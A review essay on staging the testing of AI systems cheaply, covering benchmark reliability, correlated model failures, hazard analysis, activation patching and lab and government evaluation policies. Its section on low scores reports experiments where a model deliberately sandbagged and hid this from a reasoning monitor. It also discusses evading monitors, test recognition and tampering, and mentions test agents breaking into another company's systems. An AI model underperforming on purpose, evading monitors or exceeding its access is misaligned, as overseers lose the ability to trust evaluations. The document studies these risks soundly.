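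Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that a more balanced plan could match the full set of tests for about $19,000 instead of over $47,000, a saving of about 60%. A plan that costs $8,144 would save 83%, but it aims for a somewhat lower reliability of 0.71.

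These are projections from a statistical model, and the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are imprecise because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. For example, on Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings of AI models under different scaffolds was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577).

This study is the closest of the group to staged refinement, because the model and the scaffold are both components of an agent. It suggests finding the main source of uncertainty before adding tests. If the best language model for the assistant depends on the retriever, testing the models with two more retrievers may help more than asking thousands more questions with the current one.

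### A cheap stand-in for an expensive model

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes several ways to reduce the cost of checking whether a change has made an agent worse. One is to run most trials with a cheaper language model and only a few with the real one. This method, a form of multi-fidelity estimation, works if the agent behaves similarly with both models.

The paper states that a stand-in costing at most a tenth as much as the real model would reduce total costs by a factor of 2.4 if the correlation between the two is 0.8, and by 3.7 if it is 0.9. But the appendix derives these figures for a stand-in that costs a hundredth as much. Its variance formula also implies a smaller saving. If ρ is the correlation, r is the price of the stand-in divided by that of the real model, and their results vary equally, the lowest possible cost relative to using only the real model is

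(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r)².

If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run as the other, the saving is a factor of about 1.4 for a correlation of 0.8 and 1.9 for a correlation of 0.9. If it costs a hundredth as much, the factors are 2.2 and 3.6, close to the stated figures. The tester also has to run both models on the same inputs to measure the correlation, which reduces the saving.

Bhardwaj's experiments tested other techniques but not the stand-in. One was *sequential stopping*, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough. This reduced the number of trials from 100 to 22. However, the agents passed every trial, so the results show how quickly the method can clear a reliable agent. An agent close to the acceptable pass rate would usually need more trials.

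Another technique compared patterns of behaviour, such as which tools an agent used and how long its answers were. It detected changes with a reported power of 86%, while pass-or-fail tests detected none. The pass rate never fell, so this result shows that the method is sensitive to changes in behaviour, but not that it finds harmful ones. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with agents that had deliberately been made worse.

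### Choosing a coding agent

The goal of testing may also be to choose between alternatives. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) replayed the results of 34 coding-agent runs on 48 software-repair tasks. Running every agent on every task would have cost about $5,400.

The most successful rule was *successive halving*, which spends about the same amount on each agent, drops the half with the lower success rates, and repeats this with the rest. The target was to pick, in 80% of choices, an affordable agent whose full results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the best affordable one. Successive halving reached this target for about $354, or 6.5% of the full cost. Reaching it by testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks cost $756.

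Across seven benchmarks, successive halving was cheapest on six and tied on the other. Part of this advantage came from knowing each task's cost in advance. Without that information, it was cheapest on only four. More complicated rules gave no consistent improvement. One that learned from the agents' features cost $942 on the software-repair tasks, more than random testing.

The target is also fairly easy to meet. With only 48 tasks, one agent trailed the leader by 14.6 percentage points and still counted as statistically indistinguishable from it. On another benchmark, no two agents were distinguishable, so any affordable choice counted as a success. Even with 25% of the full budget, successive halving chose the highest-scoring affordable coding agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices scored on average 1.4 points below the best.

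Selective testing also distorted the estimated cost of using an agent. Medium-difficulty tasks are useful for telling agents apart, but the hardest tasks cost 1.7 times as much per attempt, so testing only medium tasks made the agents look about 20% cheaper than they were. When Srinivasan and Menzies estimated costs from a separate random sample, the typical error fell to less than 1%.

A team could use successive halving to choose among several language models for one component, running the whole system in each test. The team should test every candidate at least once before dropping any, because the version of successive halving in this study sometimes eliminated expensive agents without testing them.

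## Systems whose parts are not cleanly separate

Testing one component at a time is useful only if the result still holds when that component works alongside the others. It usually does in the systems that the economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called *nearly decomposable*, where interactions within parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Someone predicting the temperature of one room for the next hour can ignore the other rooms. Over several days, they need to know the average temperature of each other room, but not the temperature of every cubicle.

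Suppose that a system has four components in two pairs, which exchange results in rounds. In each round, an error in one component causes an error half as large in its partner, and an error 1% as large in each of the two components of the other pair. An error of size 1 then leads to new errors of 0.52 in the next round, 0.52² in the round after that, and so on, for a total of

1 / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 2.08.

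A tester who studied one pair alone would get 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is only 4% too low. If the links between the pairs carry 20% instead of 1%, each round produces 0.9 times as many errors as the last. The total is then 10, five times the tester's estimate, even though the links within a pair are still 2.5 times as strong as those between pairs. A short test might not reveal the problem, because the gap is still small after one round, when the true total is 1.9 and the tester's estimate is 1.5.

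Simon also used the example of a safe to show how much work separable parts can save. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about 50 billion billion tries to open at random, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Component tests are like the clicks, which would be no help if the correct setting of one dial depended on the positions of the others.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature because complex things evolve faster if they are built from smaller parts that are already stable. Engineers often build software in a similar way. But training does not assemble a neural network from stable parts, so Simon's argument gives little reason to expect clean divisions inside one.

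### Four ways AI systems break the condition

Components that engineers train together can learn to compensate for each other's faults. Suppose a car's perception software reports every distance as 10% too short, and the planner has learned to start braking at a reported 45 metres. The true distance is then 50 metres, which is the right point to brake. If engineers fix only the perception software, the car starts braking 5 metres too late. If they replace only the planner, with one that brakes at a reported 50 metres, the car starts braking almost 6 metres too early. Testing each component separately would show that both are faulty, but correcting only one would make the car drive worse. The picture captions got worse for a similar reason after workers corrected the object detector. Driving systems trained end to end are especially prone to this problem, because training rewards only the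 joint result.

Components may also share a language model. The agent that writes a report and the agent that reviews it are often the same model with different instructions, so the reviewer may overlook the mistakes the writer tends to make.

Feedback loops also cause trouble. An agent with a memory reads its own earlier notes, so a rule it misread once can become a stored fact that affects every later answer. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that such an agent is no longer the system the testers examined, even if nobody has changed its software. In their example, a system maintains a picture of the military situation from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with the original observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart. If several agents share a memory,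 they may all change their behaviour at once.

Finally, an agent can change the structure of the system while it runs. A small change in one output can send even a fixed pipeline down a different route, but an agent can also call new tools or create agents that did not exist during testing. Richard and colleagues name two conditions for inferring a system's behaviour from its parts. Each component must behave much the same inside the system as it did in its test, and testers must know how the components interact. Both conditions are hard to meet when agents interact through messages they write during the run. For example, three agents might separately plan supplies, an attack and reconnaissance. Each plan could be sound but assume a different timetable, and no component test would detect the conflict.

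### Common-cause failure

Suppose two automatic checks each miss 10% of harmful answers. If they miss independently, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful answers get past both. If they miss exactly the same answers, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause, such as a shared power supply or language model, makes several components fail together.

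Even a small overlap matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes it with the formula

P(all m checks miss) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ,

where π is the share of inputs that defeat every check and α is each check's miss rate on the remaining inputs. If π is 1% and α is 9.1%, each check still misses 10% overall. But two checks together miss 1.8%, three miss 1.1%, and no number of additional checks can reduce the rate below 1%. In this example, a tenth of each check's misses have the shared cause. Reliability engineers call that share the *beta factor*.

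Parts of a system may not fail independently, even if different people wrote them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safety checks for AI agents, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs' failures were not independent.

A shared cause also distorts the ranking of components. If the two checks are independent, switching one off raises the miss rate from 1% to 10%. If they miss the same cases, switching one off leaves the rate at 10%, so each check looks unimportant and screening would exclude both from detailed testing. The coarse model should therefore include the shared language model as a separate component.

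To find out how often three or more checks all fail together, testers have to run all of them on the same inputs and count the joint failures. Measuring the overlap between pairs is not enough. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of harmful answers, and any two of them miss 2% in common. All three could miss the same 2%, or there could be no answer that all three miss. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot distinguish such cases.

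### How often current models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was more common among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of it may arise only because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

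Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models gave the same one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar patterns in their writing and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help, but it does not make them independent. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) found that models failed together 57% more often, in the median case, than expected if they differed only by chance on questions of a given difficulty.

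Chen measured the correlation between models' errors. For 15 models that were current in mid-2026, it averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same provider than between models from different providers. In a larger group of 67 models, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed on the same 5.

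The models also failed together more often when they had to write free-text answers. Every model got 10 of 79 science questions wrong in free text, but when the same questions came with a list of possible answers, at least one model got each question right. In a benchmark, safety checks that pick from a few labels may therefore fail together less often than agents that write free text. All these counts are small, and a mistake in an answer key would also make every model look wrong.

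A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones.

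Agents that carry out tasks show the same pattern. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested two agents working one after the other on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, both running on the same small open model. One agent broke the rules on 39.4% of the tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both broke them on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

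Some of that overlap arose because the second agent received the first one's mistakes. But when agents with the same model worked in parallel without seeing each other's output, both still failed in about 83% of the cases where either did. Giving one of them a different model lowered this to 62% if the new model came from the same company and 64% if it came from another, so switching companies gave no clear benefit beyond switching models. The tasks came from only six generators, so a few types of task that nearly all the agents failed could explain much of the overlap.

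A team should therefore check work with a different model from the one that produced it, but should not multiply the two models' miss rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. It also recommends measuring the overlap in the models' errors again whenever one of the models changes.

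### Accidents without a failed component

Common-cause failures involve components that fail, but Nancy Leveson argues in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also result from unsafe interactions between components that all work as intended. Suppose that a company changes its travel rules on Monday but updates the assistant's document index only on Fridays. When an employee asks about the rules on Tuesday, the retriever finds the best match in the index, the language model reports it accurately, and the output check correctly finds no personal data. The employee still gets the wrong rule, because the index contains the old one. Every component would pass its test, and the mistake would happen even if every component's failure rate in the coarse model were zero.

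Leveson's method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), looks for such cases by treating safety as a problem of control.

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, or to take it too early or too late.
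4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through missing feedback.

For the assistant, the third step would include answering after a rule has changed but before the index is updated. The fourth would show that the assistant gets no signal that the rule has changed. This suggests a test in which someone changes a rule and immediately asks the assistant about it.

Several groups have recently applied STPA to AI. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie, 2025) works through examples of systems that process language and images. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the method to study how people could lose control of AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that STPA can uncover hazards in the system around a model even though nobody fully understands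 the model itself. As evidence that the method does not take much staff time, it cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but the study concerned ordinary service reliability, and it is easier to recognise a defect's importance after the incidents have happened.

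The main objection to using STPA to guide testing is that it lists unsafe scenarios without showing which most deserves a test. Analysts can start with the losses they most want to prevent, but this ranks the losses and not the components, and a large system may have hundreds of scenarios for a single loss. STPA is therefore best used to improve the coarse model. The analyst can add the connections it uncovers, such as the one between the date of a rule change and the date of the index, and then estimate sensitivities as before. This addresses the main weakness of staged refinement, that a missing connection makes a component look harmless.

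### Inside a single network

A large language model consists of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part brings in information from other words in the text, and the MLP part processes the information at each word. Each part adds its output, a long list of numbers called an *activation*, to a running total that all later parts can read. Any part can therefore directly affect every part after it, unlike Simon's insulated rooms.

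Researchers measure how much a part matters by changing its activation and observing the effect on the answer. They can set the activation to zero or use *activation patching*, which replaces it with the activation the same part produced for another text. Both methods resemble fault injection. An exact measurement takes at least one run of the network for each part.

A gradient approximation takes much less computation than exact measurement. The *gradient* is the rate at which the answer changes when an activation changes very slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the planned change in the activation estimates the effect. A single backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all parts, so researchers can screen thousands of parts and then measure only the highest-ranked ones exactly.

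This form of staged refinement fails if the score does not change in proportion to the change in a part. Suppose a part contributes 3 to a score capped at 1. A small change to the part has no effect, so its gradient is zero and the screen drops it. But replacing the 3 with 0 could lower the score from 1 to 0. AtP*, an improved version of the gradient method, reduces some errors of this kind.

The ranking also depends on what replaces a part's activation. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) introduces a method called Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, which measures each part in two ways. The first replaces the part's activation with its activation on a similar text, and the second sets it to zero. Each score is the usual estimate of a total-order index.

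The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of two parts each. When the model completed factual sentences, the MLP part of the first layer ranked first of the 24 parts by swapping, ninth by zeroing and thirteenth by AtP*. In one example, the model had to complete "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". After the researchers swapped in the activation from a sentence about the Cologne Carnival, the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th place among the model's predictions. The gradient approximation is probably not the main reason for the low AtP* ranking, because exact zeroing did not rank the part near the top either.

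Wrong information from this part did more damage than no information, and the same can happen in a pipeline. If the retriever returns nothing, the assistant might tell the employee that it doesn't know, but if the retriever returns the wrong rule, the assistant might give a confident wrong answer. An evaluator who tested the retriever only by switching it off would underestimate its importance.

The ranking also changed with the task. When the model had to work out which of two people received something, the attention part of a late layer became the most important, as measured by swapping. In a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important part for factual sentences was the attention part of the first layer instead of the MLP part. A ranking of a network's parts therefore applies only to the network and task that produced it.

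Another test supports the swapping method. Guo and colleagues set all but two of GPT-2's 24 parts to zero. The model still completed 70% of the factual sentences correctly when they had used swapping to choose the two parts, and 57% when they had used zeroing. But both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments covered only answers of a single word or word fragment. The parts' activations also depend on one another, so the scores only approximate true Sobol indices. To limit this problem, the researchers swapped activations between similar texts and disregarded any score above 1, the maximum for a true index.

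Networks can also compensate for a part that researchers remove, a response called *self-repair*. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the attention components that copied the correct name into GPT-2 small's answer, and found that backup components took over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a larger model in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

Self-repair makes important parts look unimportant. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and part B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 if A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, and removing B does not lower it, but removing both lowers it by 3. The Shapley values, 2 for A and 1 for B, would show that both parts matter, but a network with thousands of parts has too many combinations for researchers to calculate these values exactly. They can instead remove a highly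 ranked part, repeat the screen, and see which other parts have become important.

### Other ways to divide a system

If components are too entangled to test separately, evaluators can divide the system by function instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing ten abilities separately, including memory, reasoning and attention, and comparing the results with how well people do on the same tasks. This requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. But the abilities overlap and build on one another, so a poor result in reasoning could come from a weak memory. The results also don't show engineers which component to repair. Burnell and colleagues say these tests cannot replace end-to-end tests of the tasks the system will perform.

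Dividing by scenario avoids the problem of interactions more completely. If every request belongs to exactly one scenario, the overall failure rate is the sum of

share of requests × failure rate in the scenario,

however entangled the components are. If 5% of questions concern scanned contracts and the assistant fails on 60% of those, they contribute 3 percentage points to its failure rate. An evaluator can therefore apply staged refinement to scenarios instead of components, and split or test the ones that contribute most.

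Richard and colleagues recommend a related approach for military agents, in which testers approve a system only for a specified role and set of conditions. They took the idea from automated driving, where developers specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. They warn that military conditions are much harder to list in advance, especially because an opponent will look for the ones that nobody tested. Scenarios are also not separate if the agent has a memory, because a mistake in one can affect another.

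Some tangled systems still have clear interfaces with the outside world. A group of agents may exchange unpredictable messages but can spend money only through a payment tool. Richard and colleagues describe programs that check each tool call against fixed rules before it takes effect. Testers can examine such a program thoroughly without knowing how the agents reached their decision. But the program stops only mistakes that someone can express as a rule. For example, it can block a payment above €1,000, but not a smaller payment to the wrong supplier.

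Evaluators can also treat a group of entangled components as a single component. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, provides data for such a decision. It divided the agents' work into four stages and found that at least two stages had gone wrong in 67% of failed runs. Failures in the third and fourth stages overlapped most, with both stages going wrong in 67% of the failed runs in which either did.

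On average, a stage went wrong in 55% of the failed runs, and two unrelated stages with that rate would overlap by chance in about 38% of the runs in which either went wrong. The second stage overlapped with the first in 37% and with the third in 39%, both close to chance, so an evaluator could reasonably test it separately and treat the third and fourth as one subsystem. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that differences in failure rates can distort this measure of overlap, so the evaluator should confirm the grouping with a measure that is less sensitive to those differences, such as the odds ratio. Testing stages as a group reduces the risk of missing an interaction between them but gives less information about what to fix.

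The remaining option is to test only the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour this for measuring ability, because they expect models to become harder to separate from their tools and instructions. Whole-system tests include every interaction that occurs during the test, but they may be too imprecise to detect the effect of a change. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the systems' run-to-run variation. A team trying to improve such a system first has to measure that variation, and may then need many more runs than planned.

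Results for the whole system also go out of date as an agent's memory grows. Richard and colleagues discuss keeping an unchanged copy of the tested system. The team regularly gives the same sample of real inputs to the copy and to the system in use, and compares the results. If the difference exceeds normal run-to-run variation, the team should repeat its tests, including those of components ranked as unimportant in earlier rounds.

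## How laboratories and governments stage their testing

An in-depth evaluation of a frontier AI model can take specialists weeks, so developers usually begin with quicker tests and then investigate the results that worry them. Armed forces also test complex systems in stages. Both publish their procedures in some detail, but much less evidence on how often the early tests miss a problem.

### Automated tests and expert assessments

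OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the *High* level in any area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the *Critical* level, safeguards must also be in place during its development.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations, which the company can repeat whenever a model improves, and expert-led "deep dives". The company also uses the deep dives to check that the automated evaluations measure the right things. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the deep dives happen less often than the automated evaluations.

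The testing of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how this works in practice. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. A model reaches that level if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
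- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers.

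The next round of tests had to account for the possibility that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench overstated its ability. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have remembered old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

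OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra took control of the software far more often in this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it two days later with additional safeguards.

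In this case, an early warning led to deeper tests, which confirmed it. But this does not show how often the early tests miss a problem. The stages were also less separate than the policy suggests, because experts had already contributed to the early warning.

Besides cost, another reason to screen first is that the most demanding tests can themselves do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the hacking test ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Testers therefore need stronger security before they run such tests.

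### Numerical thresholds in biology

OpenAI does not define the Critical level in cybersecurity numerically, but it publishes "indicative thresholds" for biology. A model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI uses four sets of questions about laboratory work as a guide. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of human experts' scores. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

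| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. The cheap tests let the company act without waiting for expensive experiments with people in real laboratories, which might still show that the precaution is unnecessary.

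Without the adjustment, Astra would have exceeded only two thresholds. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so the scores imply about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra got 86% of the other 44 questions right, which is still above 80%. The result therefore does not depend on assuming that Astra would have answered every refused question correctly, but with so few questions the margin is only slightly more than one standard error.

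Four other tests concern the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. In these tests, the model must predict laboratory results, such as how mutations change a protein's function. Astra reached none of the thresholds, so OpenAI did not apply the stricter Critical safeguards for biology.

OpenAI calls most of these thresholds difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussions and, for the three newest tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra came closest on a test of how well variants of a harmless virus package genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Making all four thresholds 10% easier to reach would not change the outcome, while making them 15% easier would put Astra above this one. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust to the choice of numbers, though it is harder to determine whether the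 tests capture the real danger.

### Thresholds without fixed tests

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. If a model required stronger safeguards, the company had to confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need even stronger ones.

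The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic now says that AI is developing too quickly to specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and describes the thresholds mostly in words. One threshold applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

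The threshold for automated AI research is more precise. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

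Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and uses judgement, rather than a test score, to decide which models also need their own analysis. A newly released model gets one if it is significantly more capable than every model already analysed. A model used only inside the company gets one within 30 days of Anthropic finding that it poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

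Outsiders can compare OpenAI's scores with its thresholds, whereas Anthropic's approach requires them to assess an argument. But fixed tests quickly stop being useful. OpenAI has retired two High-level cybersecurity tests because models had mastered them, and it may retire two of the four High-level biology tests for the same reason.

Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers examine its arguments. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must understand how evaluations can mislead. At a minimum, Anthropic requires a review when a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The policy is too recent for anyone to know whether such reviews find mistakes.

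### When a low score understates ability

Running quick, easy tests first makes sense only if failing one is good evidence that a model could not do the real task. A capable model may still fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. It may also refuse to answer, recognise the test and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

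OpenAI tries several prompts and supporting tools, and treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, because a model that falls short of the threshold, as it did by only 0.07 on the virus-packaging test, might have reached it with better instructions.

Refusals are the easiest problem to correct. For the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse. This version scored 0.35 on the protein test, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary model, and 0.45 on a test about coronaviruses, compared with 0.42. Refusals therefore probably hid little ability on these two tests, but the comparison does not show whether poor instructions or deliberate underperformance lowered the scores.

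OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging by telling Astra to sandbag. Astra's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size would have lowered the adjusted tacit-knowledge score in biology from 90% to 74%, below its threshold, but the other two high scores would have stayed above theirs.

A second AI model then read Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When Astra had instructions to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also has access to the model's actions, caught almost none of the cases on this test for either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret.

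The experiment measures what Astra can do when told to, not whether it sandbags on its own. When OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging. In another experiment, where Astra was told to attack a decoy server, the same kind of message made it write much less reasoning, but a monitor that saw all its actions still caught every attack. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

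Outside testers provide a further check but may have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. This ability could help it evade monitors. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

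Both companies still have a problem with AI systems recognising tests. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its tests of Astra's behaviour, and Anthropic expects that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers assess the risks assuming that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence. This advice is sensible, but following it means giving less weight to reassuring results from tests that use few resources.

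### Whether an evaluation justifies its burden

Regulators also need to decide how much testing they can require. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, an article in *Science*, apply a principle of EU law to this question. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity. Under the principle of proportionality, a required evaluation must pass three tests:

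- *Suitability:* it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, able to detect changes in ability, relevant to the specific harm and scientifically rigorous.
- *Necessity:* no other evaluation provides as much information with less burden. The burden includes money and staff time, but also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
- *Balance:* the burden does not clearly outweigh the information. This depends on how dangerous the model seems and on the size of the company.

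Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear, suggest a high risk, or are close to perfect. OpenAI followed the same logic when Astra scored 100%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones.

One example is an attacker who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. Of three tests for this risk, HonestCyberEval requires the fewest resources. It shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of this kind, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts and covers more steps of an attack, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the most varied flaws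 and gives the most precise results, but apparently requires the most resources.

Mougan and colleagues consider all three tests necessary, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if there were signs of higher risk. This order is reasonable, but the example includes no figures for burden or information, so it does not show when the next test becomes worthwhile.

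The article identifies these gaps in the research:

- how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable
- how to tell whether two evaluations are equally informative
- how to reduce the burden without losing information, and how to weigh one against the other.

Evaluators could use the value-of-information formula to weigh a test's benefit against its burden, but they would need estimates of the probability and size of the harm, which are often very uncertain. Mougan and colleagues also doubt that any single number could capture how informative an evaluation is. They conclude that, for now, the decision requires judgement, and they ask researchers who develop evaluations to publish data on burden and effectiveness.

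### US defence guidance

Military testers have to judge whole systems, of which an AI model may be only one part. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) begins from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It calls for testing at the component, subsystem, complete-system and mission levels at various points during development.

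Testers can make the first checks before anyone has chosen a design. They can ask whether enough suitable training data exist, whether the vehicle or device can supply enough power and cooling, and whether people could operate the system as planned. Answering these questions takes few resources and could stop a project that would otherwise fail years later.

Component tests must also measure what matters to the mission. In one of the guidebook's examples, a detector uses machine learning to recognise chemical weapons in air samples. If its developers are rewarded only for detecting attacks, they may accept so many false alarms that nobody can use it. A detector that samples the air once a minute and gives a false alarm for one sample in a thousand would sound more than once a day, even though an error rate of 0.1% might look excellent in a component test.

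The guidebook recommends separate tests for average and worst-case performance. A conventional test plan covers selected conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. Machine-learning models can respond very differently to almost identical inputs, so such a plan may estimate the average well but miss the worst failures. Testers can look for those failures with a sequential search, in which each result determines the next input. This search applies staged refinement to inputs instead of components. It requires a simulator that the department has approved for the purpose.

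Adding a safeguard can also require more testing. Some systems pair a machine-learning model with a simpler, more dependable backup, and a decision module switches between them. Testers then have to check that the module detects when the model is unreliable, that it switches in time, that the backup is good enough, and that the parts do not interfere with each other.

The guidebook is advice for government test teams. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains formal procedures for later operational and live-fire tests. The department describes the guidebook as the current consensus of its testing community, which is weaker support for its advice than a trial comparing test plans would be. The guidebook leaves most questions about generative AI to later editions.

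### Choosing test cases for military agents

The US military is already developing agents for battle management. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the usual ways of choosing test cases assume a stable system. One standard method divides inputs into classes that should cause similar behaviour, then tests one example from each. Another focuses on inputs near the boundaries between classes. Both methods require testers to know in advance which differences between inputs matter.

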